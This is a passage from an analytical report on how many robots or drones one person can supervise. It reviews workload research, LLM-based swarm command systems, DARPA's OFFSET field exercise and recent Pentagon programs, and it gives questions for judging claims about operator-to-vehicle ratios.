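The operator's effort grows faster than the number of vehicles, written O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate vehicles that depend on one another. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. Timing several aircraft to attack at the same moment is similarly difficult, because changing one route can upset the timing of all the others.

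The table compares the classes using invented times of 30 seconds to draw an area, 30 seconds to set a route, and 10 seconds to check that two routes fit together.

| Vehicles | Draw one search area | Set a route for each | Set routes and check every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 s | 2 min 30 s | 4 min 10 s |
| 10 | 30 s | 5 min | 12 min 30 s |
| 20 | 30 s | 10 min | 41 min 40 s |

Extra staff can divide the work of setting independent routes by each taking some of the vehicles. They help less with a synchronised attack, because they also have to coordinate with one another.

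Group commands also change the fan-out estimate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm system, points out that sending one command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot. In the earlier example, 30 seconds of help per drone gave a fan-out of 21. If the same 30 seconds served a group of ten, one person could run 21 groups, or 210 drones, assuming no drone ever needed help on its own.

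Most missions combine tasks that take the same effort for any number of robots with tasks that take more effort for each robot added. Sycara and Lewis put approving targets and identifying victims in the second group. Ordering a search takes no longer with 30 drones than with three, but 30 drones may send back ten times as many pictures for the operator to check.

The number of commands a person gives is a poor measure of workload. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, reports that people found the work more demanding with more drones, even though the number of instructions they gave did not change significantly with the size of the swarm.

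### One play, step by step

When an operator selects "survey building" from a menu and clicks on a warehouse, the software makes at least five kinds of decision that the operator would otherwise have to make.

| Step | What the software does | Choice the operator no longer makes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select vehicles | Picks the five nearest drones with suitable cameras and enough battery | Which drones go | The operator was saving one for a more urgent job |
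| Assign roles | Gives four drones a wall each and one the roof | Which drone does what | The best camera gets a blank wall |
| Plan routes | Draws a path for each drone at a safe distance from the walls | Where each drone flies | A path crosses a yard where people have just gathered |
| Resolve conflicts | Holds one drone back where two paths meet | Which drone goes first | The most important wall comes last |
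| Replace losses | Sends a spare when a battery runs low | Whether to carry on, and with which drone | The survey uses up drones that another task needs |

The operator still chooses the task and the place, and can normally cancel the play. Whether they can also make any of the other choices themselves depends on the interface. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued that using the interface should be like delegating to a capable subordinate. The operator could ask only for a survey, or could also say which drones to use and which wall to survey first. Each added detail gives the operator more control but takes time to specify.

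Adding robots can increase the machines' work even when the operator's effort stays constant. Sycara and Lewis report that systems that assign roles this way need so much communication that they become too slow with very large numbers of robots. Small teams within a large population can still coordinate, so a company with hundreds of vehicles may need many separate plays. The operator then has to keep track of the plays, so the operator's effort grows with the number of groups.

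### What experiments with plays and robot leaders found

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested delegation in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directed up to eight robots against an opposing team. Players could call plays, steer robots from point to point, or do both. Having both options improved performance, which makes sense because a play covers only situations its designers foresaw, and manual control let players handle the rest.

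In the US Army's RoboLeader experiments, a software agent acted like a squad leader between the operator and the robots, changing the robots' plans as the mission developed. *Roboleader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2010) compared teams of four and eight robots. With eight, people detected fewer targets and had poorer situation awareness. The number of robots also affected the workload they reported. Even when an agent plans the routes, the operator has more video to search as the team grows.

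In a later experiment by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011), the robots had to surround a target. People reported a significantly higher workload when they directed the robots manually than when RoboLeader helped. Frequent video-game players surrounded the target better and had better situation awareness than people who seldom played, so results can depend on the operators as well as the software.

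The agent can also be wrong. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had people supervise four ground robots with a RoboLeader that made mistakes. How well people did tasks that required a lot of visual scanning depended on whether RoboLeader tended to raise false alarms or miss problems. Unlike a mistake in one robot's route, a group-level mistake can affect several robots at once.

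The US Air Force's IMPACT project used plays with larger, mixed fleets. One operator defended a simulated military base with about a dozen air, ground and sea vehicles, and could call plays by voice, touch or mouse. IMPACT combined plays with automatic route planning and advice on which vehicles to use, so its results don't show how much the plays alone helped.

All three projects used simulated vehicles, and none used many more than a dozen. Their results support using plays to reduce the work of giving orders, but they don't show that the method works with a hundred vehicles. That evidence has to come from larger trials, such as the DARPA field exercises, in which commanders also used plays.

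### Steering a swarm that follows local rules

A play normally relies on software that plans for the whole group. Some swarms have no group plan. Each robot follows a few rules about its neighbours, such as keeping its distance, matching their direction and not straying too far, and the group's behaviour emerges from those rules. The swarm can survive the loss of any one robot, but an operator has no plan to consult to see what it will do next.

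Even two drones can behave unexpectedly. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) works through an example in which two drones hovering 100 metres apart try to close the gap to 50. They fly towards each other at up to 10 metres per second each, and each can change speed by 10 metres per second every second. If they start braking only when they are 50 metres apart, they stop at 40, back away to 60 and keep swinging between the two. An operator might halve the acceleration, hoping for smoother flight, but the gap would then swing between 30 and 70 metres because the drones would take longer to stop.

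Saffre and colleagues distinguish two ways to steer a swarm. In direct control, the operator flies one drone while the others keep formation around it, or changes a setting such as the distance between drones. In indirect control, the operator changes the goal, for example by painting an area on a map for the swarm to patrol. They recommend direct control for short manoeuvres and indirect control for missions that last hours or days. They base this recommendation on simulations of the drones, and it still needs to be tested with operators.

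Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, developed an indirect method for commanding ground robots. The operator paints areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green. Each robot plans its own path so that the swarm spends more time in the more important areas. The order stands until the operator changes it, and if some robots break down, the rest carry on. With direct control, the operator may lose influence over the swarm if its leader breaks down.

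Meyer and colleagues tested the method with up to 50 simulated robots and a smaller real team. The tests show that the same drawing can direct swarms of different sizes, but not how much attention the operator must give them.

People can sometimes improve on what a swarm would do by itself. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. They selected robots with a box and gave them a command, or placed beacons that influenced any robots nearby. A simple algorithm written for the task beat both methods in open spaces. Among obstacles and walls, where the algorithm performed less well, people who selected robots did better than it did.

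Some groups, such as a flock of birds near an airport, can't receive commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people use a virtual sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds. In one version, participants steered the dog with a joystick. In the other, they told it to circle left, circle right, drive the group forward or stop, and software worked out the dog's path from the shape of the flock.

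Participants herded an average of 20 animals into the pen with the group-level commands and ten with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the group-level commands, at 9.66 instead of 11.87 on a 21-point scale. But ten of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two. The software had the exact position of the pen and of every animal, so the advantage could be smaller outdoors, where the software would have to find the animals first.

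### When a new command comes too soon

Neglect benevolence, the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while, arises because a swarm needs time to settle after each command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied it with 40 simulated robots that misjudged their own direction (*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2012). When the operator told them all to head north, each set off in a slightly different direction. Every two seconds, each robot turned towards the average direction of its neighbours, until most of the group was heading the same way. If the operator sent a new heading before then, the errors returned and the process had to start again.

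Twenty-one people steered the swarm around an open area with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. In one condition, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm and its replies took another ten. Another condition had the same delay, but the display predicted where each robot would be. Connectivity in the table is a mathematical measure of how well the robots' links held the group together.

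| Condition | Commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

People gave fewer commands when they had to wait for the results, and the swarm held together better. With the delay alone, however, they found significantly fewer targets, so a better-connected swarm didn't guarantee a better search. With the predictive display as well, they gave about a third fewer commands than with no delay and found nearly as many targets. This suggests that many of the extra commands people gave without a delay added little, although the experiment didn't test waiting separately from the delay.

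Walker and colleagues also found that operators had to choose between pulling the robots together early, which covered more ground but left larger errors in direction, and letting the directions settle first, which risked the group splitting up. An operator used to single vehicles may see a scattered swarm and send another correction when waiting would be better. A display showing how closely the robots' directions match could help the operator decide when to step in.

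### Finding and fixing one faulty vehicle

Thinking about a group as a unit makes it harder to notice a problem with one member. According to *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, a summary of US Army research, people tend to see more than three or four objects as a single group. They can quickly judge its average direction or position, which is useful for steering. But the average hides individual faults. If 29 drones have 62 per cent of their battery left and one has 5 per cent, the average is still about 60 per cent.

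*Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that people are not good at telling when robots break away from a flock, or how many have done so. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues asked people whether a simulated search-and-rescue swarm was misbehaving because of faulty robots or malicious ones. Participants' accuracy depended on the type of problem, so an operator may notice that a swarm is performing badly without knowing whether to repair the robots or treat the problem as an attack.

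Software can help by checking each vehicle, but its warnings must be well timed. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes gradual wear in sensors and motors as a common cause of failure that research on swarms had overlooked. Reporting wear too early interrupts useful work, but waiting too long may leave the robot unable to reach a safe place for repair.

Group commands can also make the software ignore stragglers. In the sheepdog experiment, one animal that broke away could shift the software's estimate of the flock's centre and send the dog to the wrong place. Yadav and colleagues fixed this by excluding groups of fewer than three animals from the calculation. This kept the commands working for the rest of the flock, but a fleet operator using the same fix would need a separate alarm for a lost drone.

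Once the operator has found a faulty vehicle, dealing with it takes up the effort that the group command saved. If the drones depend on one another, removing one may also mean changing the others' routes. Interfaces that show a swarm as a heat map can reduce workload by hiding the details of single vehicles, as Hunt and colleagues note, but they need to let the operator get those details back quickly when something goes wrong.

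### Mixed-reality tables

*FleetScape* is designed to make that switch easier. The operator wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying around it. They can zoom in on one drone to fly it by hand or change its route, while the others carry on by themselves, and then zoom out. Six experienced drone pilots used it to inspect five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

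As the fleet grew from five drones to ten and then 15, the pilots' awareness of the overall mission changed little, with average scores of 0.76, 0.71 and 0.70 out of 1. Their awareness of the drones' condition fell from 0.86 to 0.63 and then 0.61, and their workload rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With 15 drones, some pilots stopped trying to improve the inspection and stepped in only when something went wrong. The fan-out formula gave a limit of 10.6 drones for the task, and most pilots preferred five or ten.

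Each drone covered an average of 38.2 inspection points in the fleet of ten but only 32.1 in the fleet of 15. Some of this drop was unavoidable rather than a sign of overload, because the site had only 532 points and 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 without repeating any.

The experiment didn't compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether the miniature city is better. It does suggest that the display was missing a way to group drones. Two pilots asked to group them, for example by building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. The headset made it easier to see and reach each drone, but the pilots still had to deal with problems one drone at a time.

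### Turning spoken orders into group plans

A menu of plays limits operators to the tasks on it. Since 2025, several groups have tried to remove that limit with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan for several vehicles.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that turns spoken instructions and marks on a map into a program for three simulated drones. One drone maps obstacles, one searches for survivors and one relays radio signals. The operator reads a summary of the plan and approves or corrects it. Ten operators tried four methods in ten disaster scenarios each.

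| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Unadapted language model | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system, no human check | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system with human check | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The human check added an average of 76 seconds and raised the success rate by 32 percentage points. Half the failures without the check happened when drones flew into strong winds that appeared after the mission began. The operator could correct the plan after a weather alert that the system had no way to foresee.

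The fall in workload is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe it as 42.9 per cent, but 42.9 is the difference in points, and the fall is about 60 per cent. More importantly, they compared the system with writing and debugging code by hand. Few drone operators work that way, so the result can't show that speaking an order is easier than calling a play from a menu.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order of tasks, such as rescuing casualties before fighting fires. The model generates possible steps for each task, the rules exclude steps in the wrong order, and a scheduler assigns the work to robots. In one simulated chemical plant accident, one operator supervised 40 robots as they dealt with 41 tasks in 11 minutes.

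Eighteen volunteers, three of them professionals, compared the system with manual planning. The average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, or 77 per cent, and non-experts took 48 seconds to plan instead of 101. The abstract also gives a 49 per cent fall in physiological stress, but in the body of the paper that figure comes from the workload questionnaire. Stress measured from heart rate and skin response fell by 11.2 per cent.

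The operator was still busy, performing 140 operations on the interface during the 11-minute simulation, or about one every five seconds. Most of these identified or confirmed things the robots had seen. That work grows with the number of discoveries, even if the software plans the whole response. In a separate test, the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4 without human checks.

Other systems have been tested on how well they plan missions, but not on how well a person can supervise them. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones and estimates how long it will take, so that an operator can decide how many to send. The paper reports 255 simulated missions without human participants and treats the benefits for operators as hypotheses. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system in which a language model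 only translates the operator's intent and a separate set of rules can block unsafe actions. The system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but this does not show that one person could supervise that many.

After their simulations, Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested eight real robots with three operators. The robots completed all eight tasks in a ten-minute trial on a model industrial site measuring 16 by 14 metres. The operators intervened an average of 16 times each, or about once every 38 seconds.

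## Checking field claims that one person runs a large swarm

The main evidence that one person can command about a hundred vehicles outdoors comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the program began in 2017 and was meant to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a system and brought it to the final exercise at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues belonged to the Raytheon team and published its commanders' workload data.

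### The mission and the interface

The exercise took place in a mock town about 305 metres across, with some 45 buildings, power lines and trees. Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for people, bombs, clues and the swarm's target. Some codes had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a vehicle that got too close. A neutralised drone flew back to the launch area, and a neutralised rover drove to a simulated medic if the swarm had found one. Missions had three phases: survey the town, use the findings to locate the target, and secure it.

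The Raytheon team's vehicles were small and cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, so drones kept returning for fresh batteries, which people had to install. More vehicles therefore took part in a shift than were working at any moment.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a cinder-block room with no view of the swarm. The headset showed a model of the town, like the sand tables officers use to plan battles. Using two hand controllers, the commander could turn, enlarge and move the model, or point at a vehicle to see its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route. A panel on the left listed the tasks under way, and one on the right listed threats. A synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

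The team wrote a mission plan before each shift. It appeared above the model as a tree of group tasks, with buttons to start each stage, so one press could launch dozens of vehicles. The interface had no practical way to change the plan during the mission. If the swarm found something unexpected, the commander had to create new tasks, either naming the vehicles or letting the software assign them.

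### What the sensors recorded

Two people, A and B, took turns as commander. The team completed 20 shifts and collected workload data in 12 of them. Because of rain, the first four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. The other eight took place at the range. The commander wore a chest strap and a microphone, and a meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined the signals into the same kind of workload score as in the Wing study. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

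The commanders were overloaded in 377 of the 12,181 usable readings, or 3.1 per cent, which is about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2 per cent, which is apparently the overload readings divided by the normal readings alone.) The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The table shows how many vehicles the team prepared for each shift, which is more than were active at once.

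| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Readings in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | A | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | B | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | A | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | A | About 90 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
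| 17 Nov, 12:00 | B | 118, then 81 | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | A and B | 140 | 50 | 0% (A only) |

Fleet size explains little of the variation in overload. The share of readings that showed overload was highest in a conference room with 26 virtual vehicles, while A had almost no overload with about 90 real ones. But B accounted for 263 of the 377 overload readings and was in command for the two hardest shifts at the range, so the totals don't show how much of the overload was due to B and how much to the circumstances. The records of individual shifts are more useful.

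### The shift with visitors watching

On 16 November, DARPA invited 35 people from the armed services and other agencies to watch the field experiment (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). The Raytheon team prepared 91 real vehicles (81 drones and ten rovers). It planned to launch them all at once and keep as many as possible moving while the visitors were there. B was in command.

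B started the plan at 10:00, and its eight group tasks sent vehicles out within seconds. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different vehicles deployed, many more than once. So many left from the same small area that they blocked one another. A blocked vehicle tries to find a new path by itself, and a commander would normally wait for it to do so. Because visitors were watching, B stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and the workload score spiked at about 10:03.

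The score peaked at 70 at 10:07, when B was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. Drones fly home by themselves in either case, so B couldn't tell which from their movements alone.

By 10:15 so many vehicles were out of action that one person walked through the launch area reviving them with a Bluetooth device while others changed batteries. B prepared new orders and issued 14 tasks between 10:19 and 10:20. Over the next five minutes B was often overloaded, as larger groups set off and blocked one another again. By then the simulated enemy was neutralising vehicles, so the number of active ones was falling.

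While the visitors watched, 70 of the 432 readings (16.2 per cent) were in overload. After they left, the share fell to 4.7 per cent, even though the team added 30 virtual vehicles and B deployed 103 different vehicles. The longest spell of overload in the shift, three minutes and 35 seconds, also came after the visitors had left. B was again checking how many vehicles were still active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries.

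Blocked vehicles, unclear status and new tasks therefore seem to have affected the workload more than the number of vehicles did. Fleet size still matters indirectly, because a larger fleet in a small area has more vehicles that can block one another and more whose status is unclear.

### When the network failed

The longest spell, four minutes, came the next day, when few vehicles were moving. The cellular network that linked the swarm to the commander kept failing for the first hour and a half. After each network restart, the team had to restart every vehicle. Between 12:44 and 12:48, B was trying to give orders to 30 virtual vehicles through a system that wasn't working properly, and the score averaged 65.

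At 13:31 the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, the strongest it had ever worked in. Almost at once, drones of the oldest type began falling, probably because of the wind. The headset was no longer showing where the vehicles were, and B couldn't give orders until the connection returned. Other team members were asking for a recall, but B couldn't start one until 13:37.

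A described similar trouble on other days. At one point the vehicle positions on the display were at least 30 seconds old, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," A told the researchers. A group command saves effort only if the commander can safely leave the choice of vehicles to the software, and A also felt overloaded when that choice couldn't be trusted. On one shift with both real and virtual drones, A had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

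Both commanders also said that colleagues' questions added to their workload. Each time, they had to work out what the person wanted and then find their place in the virtual town again.

### How far to trust the workload score

The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload, even though the job is mostly visual. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around its average.

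Using a fixed average for visual workload hides moments when there was too much to look at, so the true share of overload could be higher than 3.1 per cent. It may also stop the score from falling very low. None of the 12,181 readings fell to the underload threshold of 25, but A still scored about 35 at 14:20 and 14:30 on 18 November while waiting with nothing to do. The lack of underload readings doesn't show that the commanders always had enough to do.

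Stress, however, raised the score. On 16 November, between 10:30 and the start of the long status check at 10:43, B's estimated cognitive workload barely changed, from 55 to 56, but physical workload rose from 25 to 63 and lifted the overall score from 52 to 61. B wasn't moving enough to explain the rise, which the researchers attribute to stress and fatigue affecting heart rate and breathing. Nerves may also account for part of the 16.2 per cent in front of the visitors. B rated the stress at seven out of seven shortly before the shift and six at its start.

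The commanders' own accounts don't match the scores well either. Commander A described being "red lined", although only 1.7 per cent of A's readings were in overload. Commander B, with 4.8 per cent, didn't recall ever being too overloaded to perform well. The score is useful for finding difficult moments within a shift, but the overall percentage could be too high or too low.

A low workload score can also mean that the swarm isn't doing much. On the afternoon of 18 November, the two Raytheon commanders shared 140 real vehicles and 50 virtual ones, and commander A was never in overload. But the network failed repeatedly, and when commander B ordered five drones to attack one target, only one took off.

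### What the exercise leaves untested

Both commanders joined the project in 2017, helped build the system, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with a week's training might do much worse. DARPA planned to test this. Steinquest reported that the next step was an Army event where a trained soldier would command the swarm instead of an engineer.

The targets also made the job easier, because they carried printed codes that software could identify by looking them up in a table. A drone searching for real people and bombs would sometimes be wrong, and someone would have to check its findings. Adams and colleagues accept that this could raise the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network couldn't carry much of it.

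Virtual vehicles were easier to command than real ones because they couldn't block one another and always carried out their orders. After the visitors left, B deployed 103 vehicles, some of them virtual, and not all 103 were active at the same time.

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but other people did much of the work. They changed batteries, looked after the vehicles, watched for danger and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. One team member was responsible for deciding which plans and tasks to issue, and sometimes told the commander which building to survey. The researcher collecting the data relayed radio messages.

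The study objectively measured only workload, not missed targets, mistaken orders or how long a vehicle in trouble waited for help. The results therefore suggest only that an expert with good support can give group tasks to a swarm of about a hundred real and virtual vehicles, usually without long periods of estimated overload.

### The other team's five roles

The Northrop Grumman team commanded more vehicles and reported its staffing more explicitly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes five roles. The team settled on them over several exercises, based on how much one person could handle without being overloaded.

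| Role | Main job | People at the final exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Decides what the swarm should do next | 1 |
| Swarm operator | Turns those decisions into commands and reports what the swarm finds | 1 |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and each vehicle, and fixes faults remotely | 1 |
| Field operations officer | Organises launch, recovery, repairs and safety | 1 |
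| Field support | Prepares, recovers and watches the vehicles | 8 or 9 |

An engineer from the company that made the radios also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people. The team reports that one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Counting everyone, there were 12 or 13 vehicles per person. If better hardware removed the need for field staff, the commander, operator and health engineer would still be needed, which is 58 vehicles per person.

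The health engineer's job matters most for the 1:174 ratio, because the Northrop operator could pass faults in single vehicles to somebody else. The operator was therefore spared much of the work that usually limits how many vehicles one person can supervise.

The program's manager, Timothy Chung, also described two people. According to Steinquest, he wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander. In the Raytheon team, the person in the headset was called the commander but also entered the orders, so "one person" meant different things in the two teams.

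The Northrop vehicles mostly carried out only the first phase, reconnaissance. Errors in their sensors and in their estimates of their own position kept the rovers from moving precisely enough to enter buildings. Hardware faults and gaps in the automation sometimes kept the operator from creating useful tasks, so the vehicles sat idle. Idle vehicles need little attention, so a ratio of vehicles to operators that includes them can look better because the system is working badly.

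The paper gives one measure of results, the number of printed codes the swarm detected. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 of the 1,901 codes around the town in the first 20 minutes. That is fast, but the count doesn't show whether the swarm found the most important codes or whether the operator noticed them.

Publicity for the exercise left out most of these details. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No shift with published workload data matches that report, and the only such shift with more than 118 real vehicles had two commanders. The same article mentioned the 600 detections along with Northrop's 174 vehicles, but the detections came from the smaller run. DARPA's total of more than 300 platforms combined both teams, which operated at the same time in separate halves of the town.

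### Six questions to ask about a claim

The two teams' experience suggests what to ask when someone says that one person can run a large swarm.

1. **How many vehicles were active at once?** Ask for the average as well as the peak, and for separate counts of real, virtual and idle vehicles. A total for the whole shift will be higher if vehicles take turns.
2. **What did the person decide?** Starting a plan that someone else wrote is much less work than choosing targets, vehicles and routes as events unfold.
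3. **Who else was working?** Count everyone who planned the mission, launched or repaired vehicles, watched for danger, handled faults or told the operator what to do.
4. **How often did communications fail?** Ask how old the information on the screen was, and what the vehicles did when they lost contact.
5. **What went wrong that nobody had planned?** A rehearsed demonstration in good weather mostly tests the plan. Ask how the operator dealt with several problems at once.
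6. **Which errors did anyone measure?** Useful figures include missed targets, wrong orders, collisions and how long vehicles waited for help. A low workload score can't replace them.

A claim that answers only the first question gives the size of the fleet but little information about how well anyone supervised it. Answering the third question can change the ratio the most. For Northrop's team, it reduced the ratio from 174 vehicles per person to about 13.

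### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched this Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DIU, 2026). Companies had to pass increasingly difficult tests to stay in the competition.

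Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each drone still needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. A system that let one person run four drones would greatly reduce the manpower needed, but it would still be far below the OFFSET figures.

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that the program had advanced. The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes software that lets a single operator direct vehicles in several domains. It gives no number of vehicles and no information about support staff, lost connections, unexpected events or operators' errors. The department promises to publish results when the challenge ends. The launch announcement didn't set a ratio of vehicles to operators either, so there is no public target to compare the results with.

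"One operator, mixed fleet" could accurately describe one person with three vehicles. The Air Force's IMPACT project had already put one person in charge of about a dozen air, ground and sea vehicles in simulation. The new program would go further if it did the same outdoors, with ordinary troops and equipment from different makers, but the announcement doesn't say whether it has.

The November announcement also quotes an official who says the new capabilities reduce operators' workload. That official works for the office that the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put in charge of integrating all uncrewed systems programs. The claim may be right, but it comes from people with a stake in the program, and no one has published measurements to support it yet.

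The plans are clearer about what the person should decide. In the launch announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that commanders should state the effects they want, along with limits, timing and priorities. The software would presumably choose the vehicles and routes. NextGenDefense reports that swarms must stay within limits the operator sets.

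Donovan also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. That is a demanding standard, since OFFSET's commanders found that one of their hardest tasks was finding out what the vehicles were doing. Evaluators could test whether an operator meets it by stopping a mission at random moments and asking which vehicles have failed, which are waiting and what the rest are trying to do. They could then compare the answers with the vehicles' records to calculate an error rate.

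Communications will be harder in war than they were at Fort Campbell. TechRadar lists jamming, limited bandwidth and the need for more computing power on board as obstacles to real swarms. The OFFSET teams had trouble with communications even on a friendly training site. Northrop's team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, lost contact with vehicles among the concrete buildings and switched to radios that relay messages between vehicles. Raytheon's team kept a central base station, and when the station failed, it held up the real vehicles for long stretches of two shifts. A fair test of the Orchestrator would cut some links without warning and measure how long the operator takes to notice and recover.

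A separate Pentagon request for swarms has similar gaps. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the request calls for "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command", but neither phrase contains a number. A supplier could reduce intervention by giving the operator fewer chances to intervene, which would raise the number of vehicles per operator without improving supervision. How much authority the person keeps over the use of force is a separate question.

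### Claims from Ukraine and Europe

Defense One (2026) reported in January that Ukrainian units operate one drone at a time, even though Ukraine sent its front-line units more than a million drones in 2025. Mass use of drones is therefore not evidence that one person can run many at once. Ukrainian swarm software may change how many drones one person can operate, but a claim about it needs to distinguish drones flying together in one attack from drones a unit launches over a day.

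Suppose a company reports that one operator attacked a position with ten drones. If one person planned the mission, two prepared and launched the drones, and a fourth confirmed the targets, the attack took four people. That could still be a big improvement on ten pilots. But if the drones flew fixed routes to fixed points, the attack shows that they can be launched together, and an army can learn little from it about how many drones one person could redirect when the targets move.

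In combat, the enemy creates problems that nobody has rehearsed, which a trial can't do. But combat results are harder to verify, because drones that disappear may have been jammed, shot down or sent to the wrong place. In European trials, organisers can record every vehicle's position and every order on the test range, but they usually also choose the weather, the radio conditions and the surprises. A trial with six drones and a published error count would be more useful for setting a ratio of drones to operators than a display of sixty drones with no error count.

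### Fighter pilots with uncrewed wingmen

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. Most of the experiments used to estimate how many drones one operator can supervise don't transfer to this job, because in them the operator sits at a desk and can give the drones full attention. A pilot also has to fly an aircraft, watch for threats and answer the radio.

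An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each uncrewed wingman takes up 4.8 per cent of the pilot's time, like the drone in the fan-out example. If the pilot's own aircraft and other duties take 60 per cent, the remaining 40 per cent is enough for eight wingmen. Keeping total utilisation to the usual guideline of 70 per cent reduces that to two. If those duties take 90 per cent during a fight, two wingmen would fill almost all the remaining time, and the guideline would allow none.

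All three answers describe the same pilot and the same wingmen, so a simulator study needs to report what else the pilot was doing. It should also measure how well the pilot flew and fought with no wingmen and then with each larger number. Otherwise a pilot could appear to manage four wingmen while missing threats to their own aircraft. The most useful test would include the worst few minutes of a mission, when the pilot is under attack and the wingmen are most likely to need new instructions.

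A second crew member, a ground controller or a researcher who quietly deals with software faults may also be helping, which changes the ratio of people to vehicles, as the health engineer's help did at Fort Campbell. If the wingmen carry on with their last orders whenever the pilot is busy, the study should report what they did during that time, because a pilot who gives two orders in ten minutes may be supervising them well or may have forgotten about them.

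## Staffing for surges and setting legal ratios

A fleet can have enough operators for its average workload and still leave vehicles stranded when one event makes many of them need help at once. Suppose 40 vehicles each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. One operator would be busy for 20 minutes of each hour, a utilisation of 33 per cent. If a storm makes all 40 vehicles request help at the same moment, the work still totals 20 minutes, but the last vehicle waits 19.5 minutes while the operator helps the other 39.

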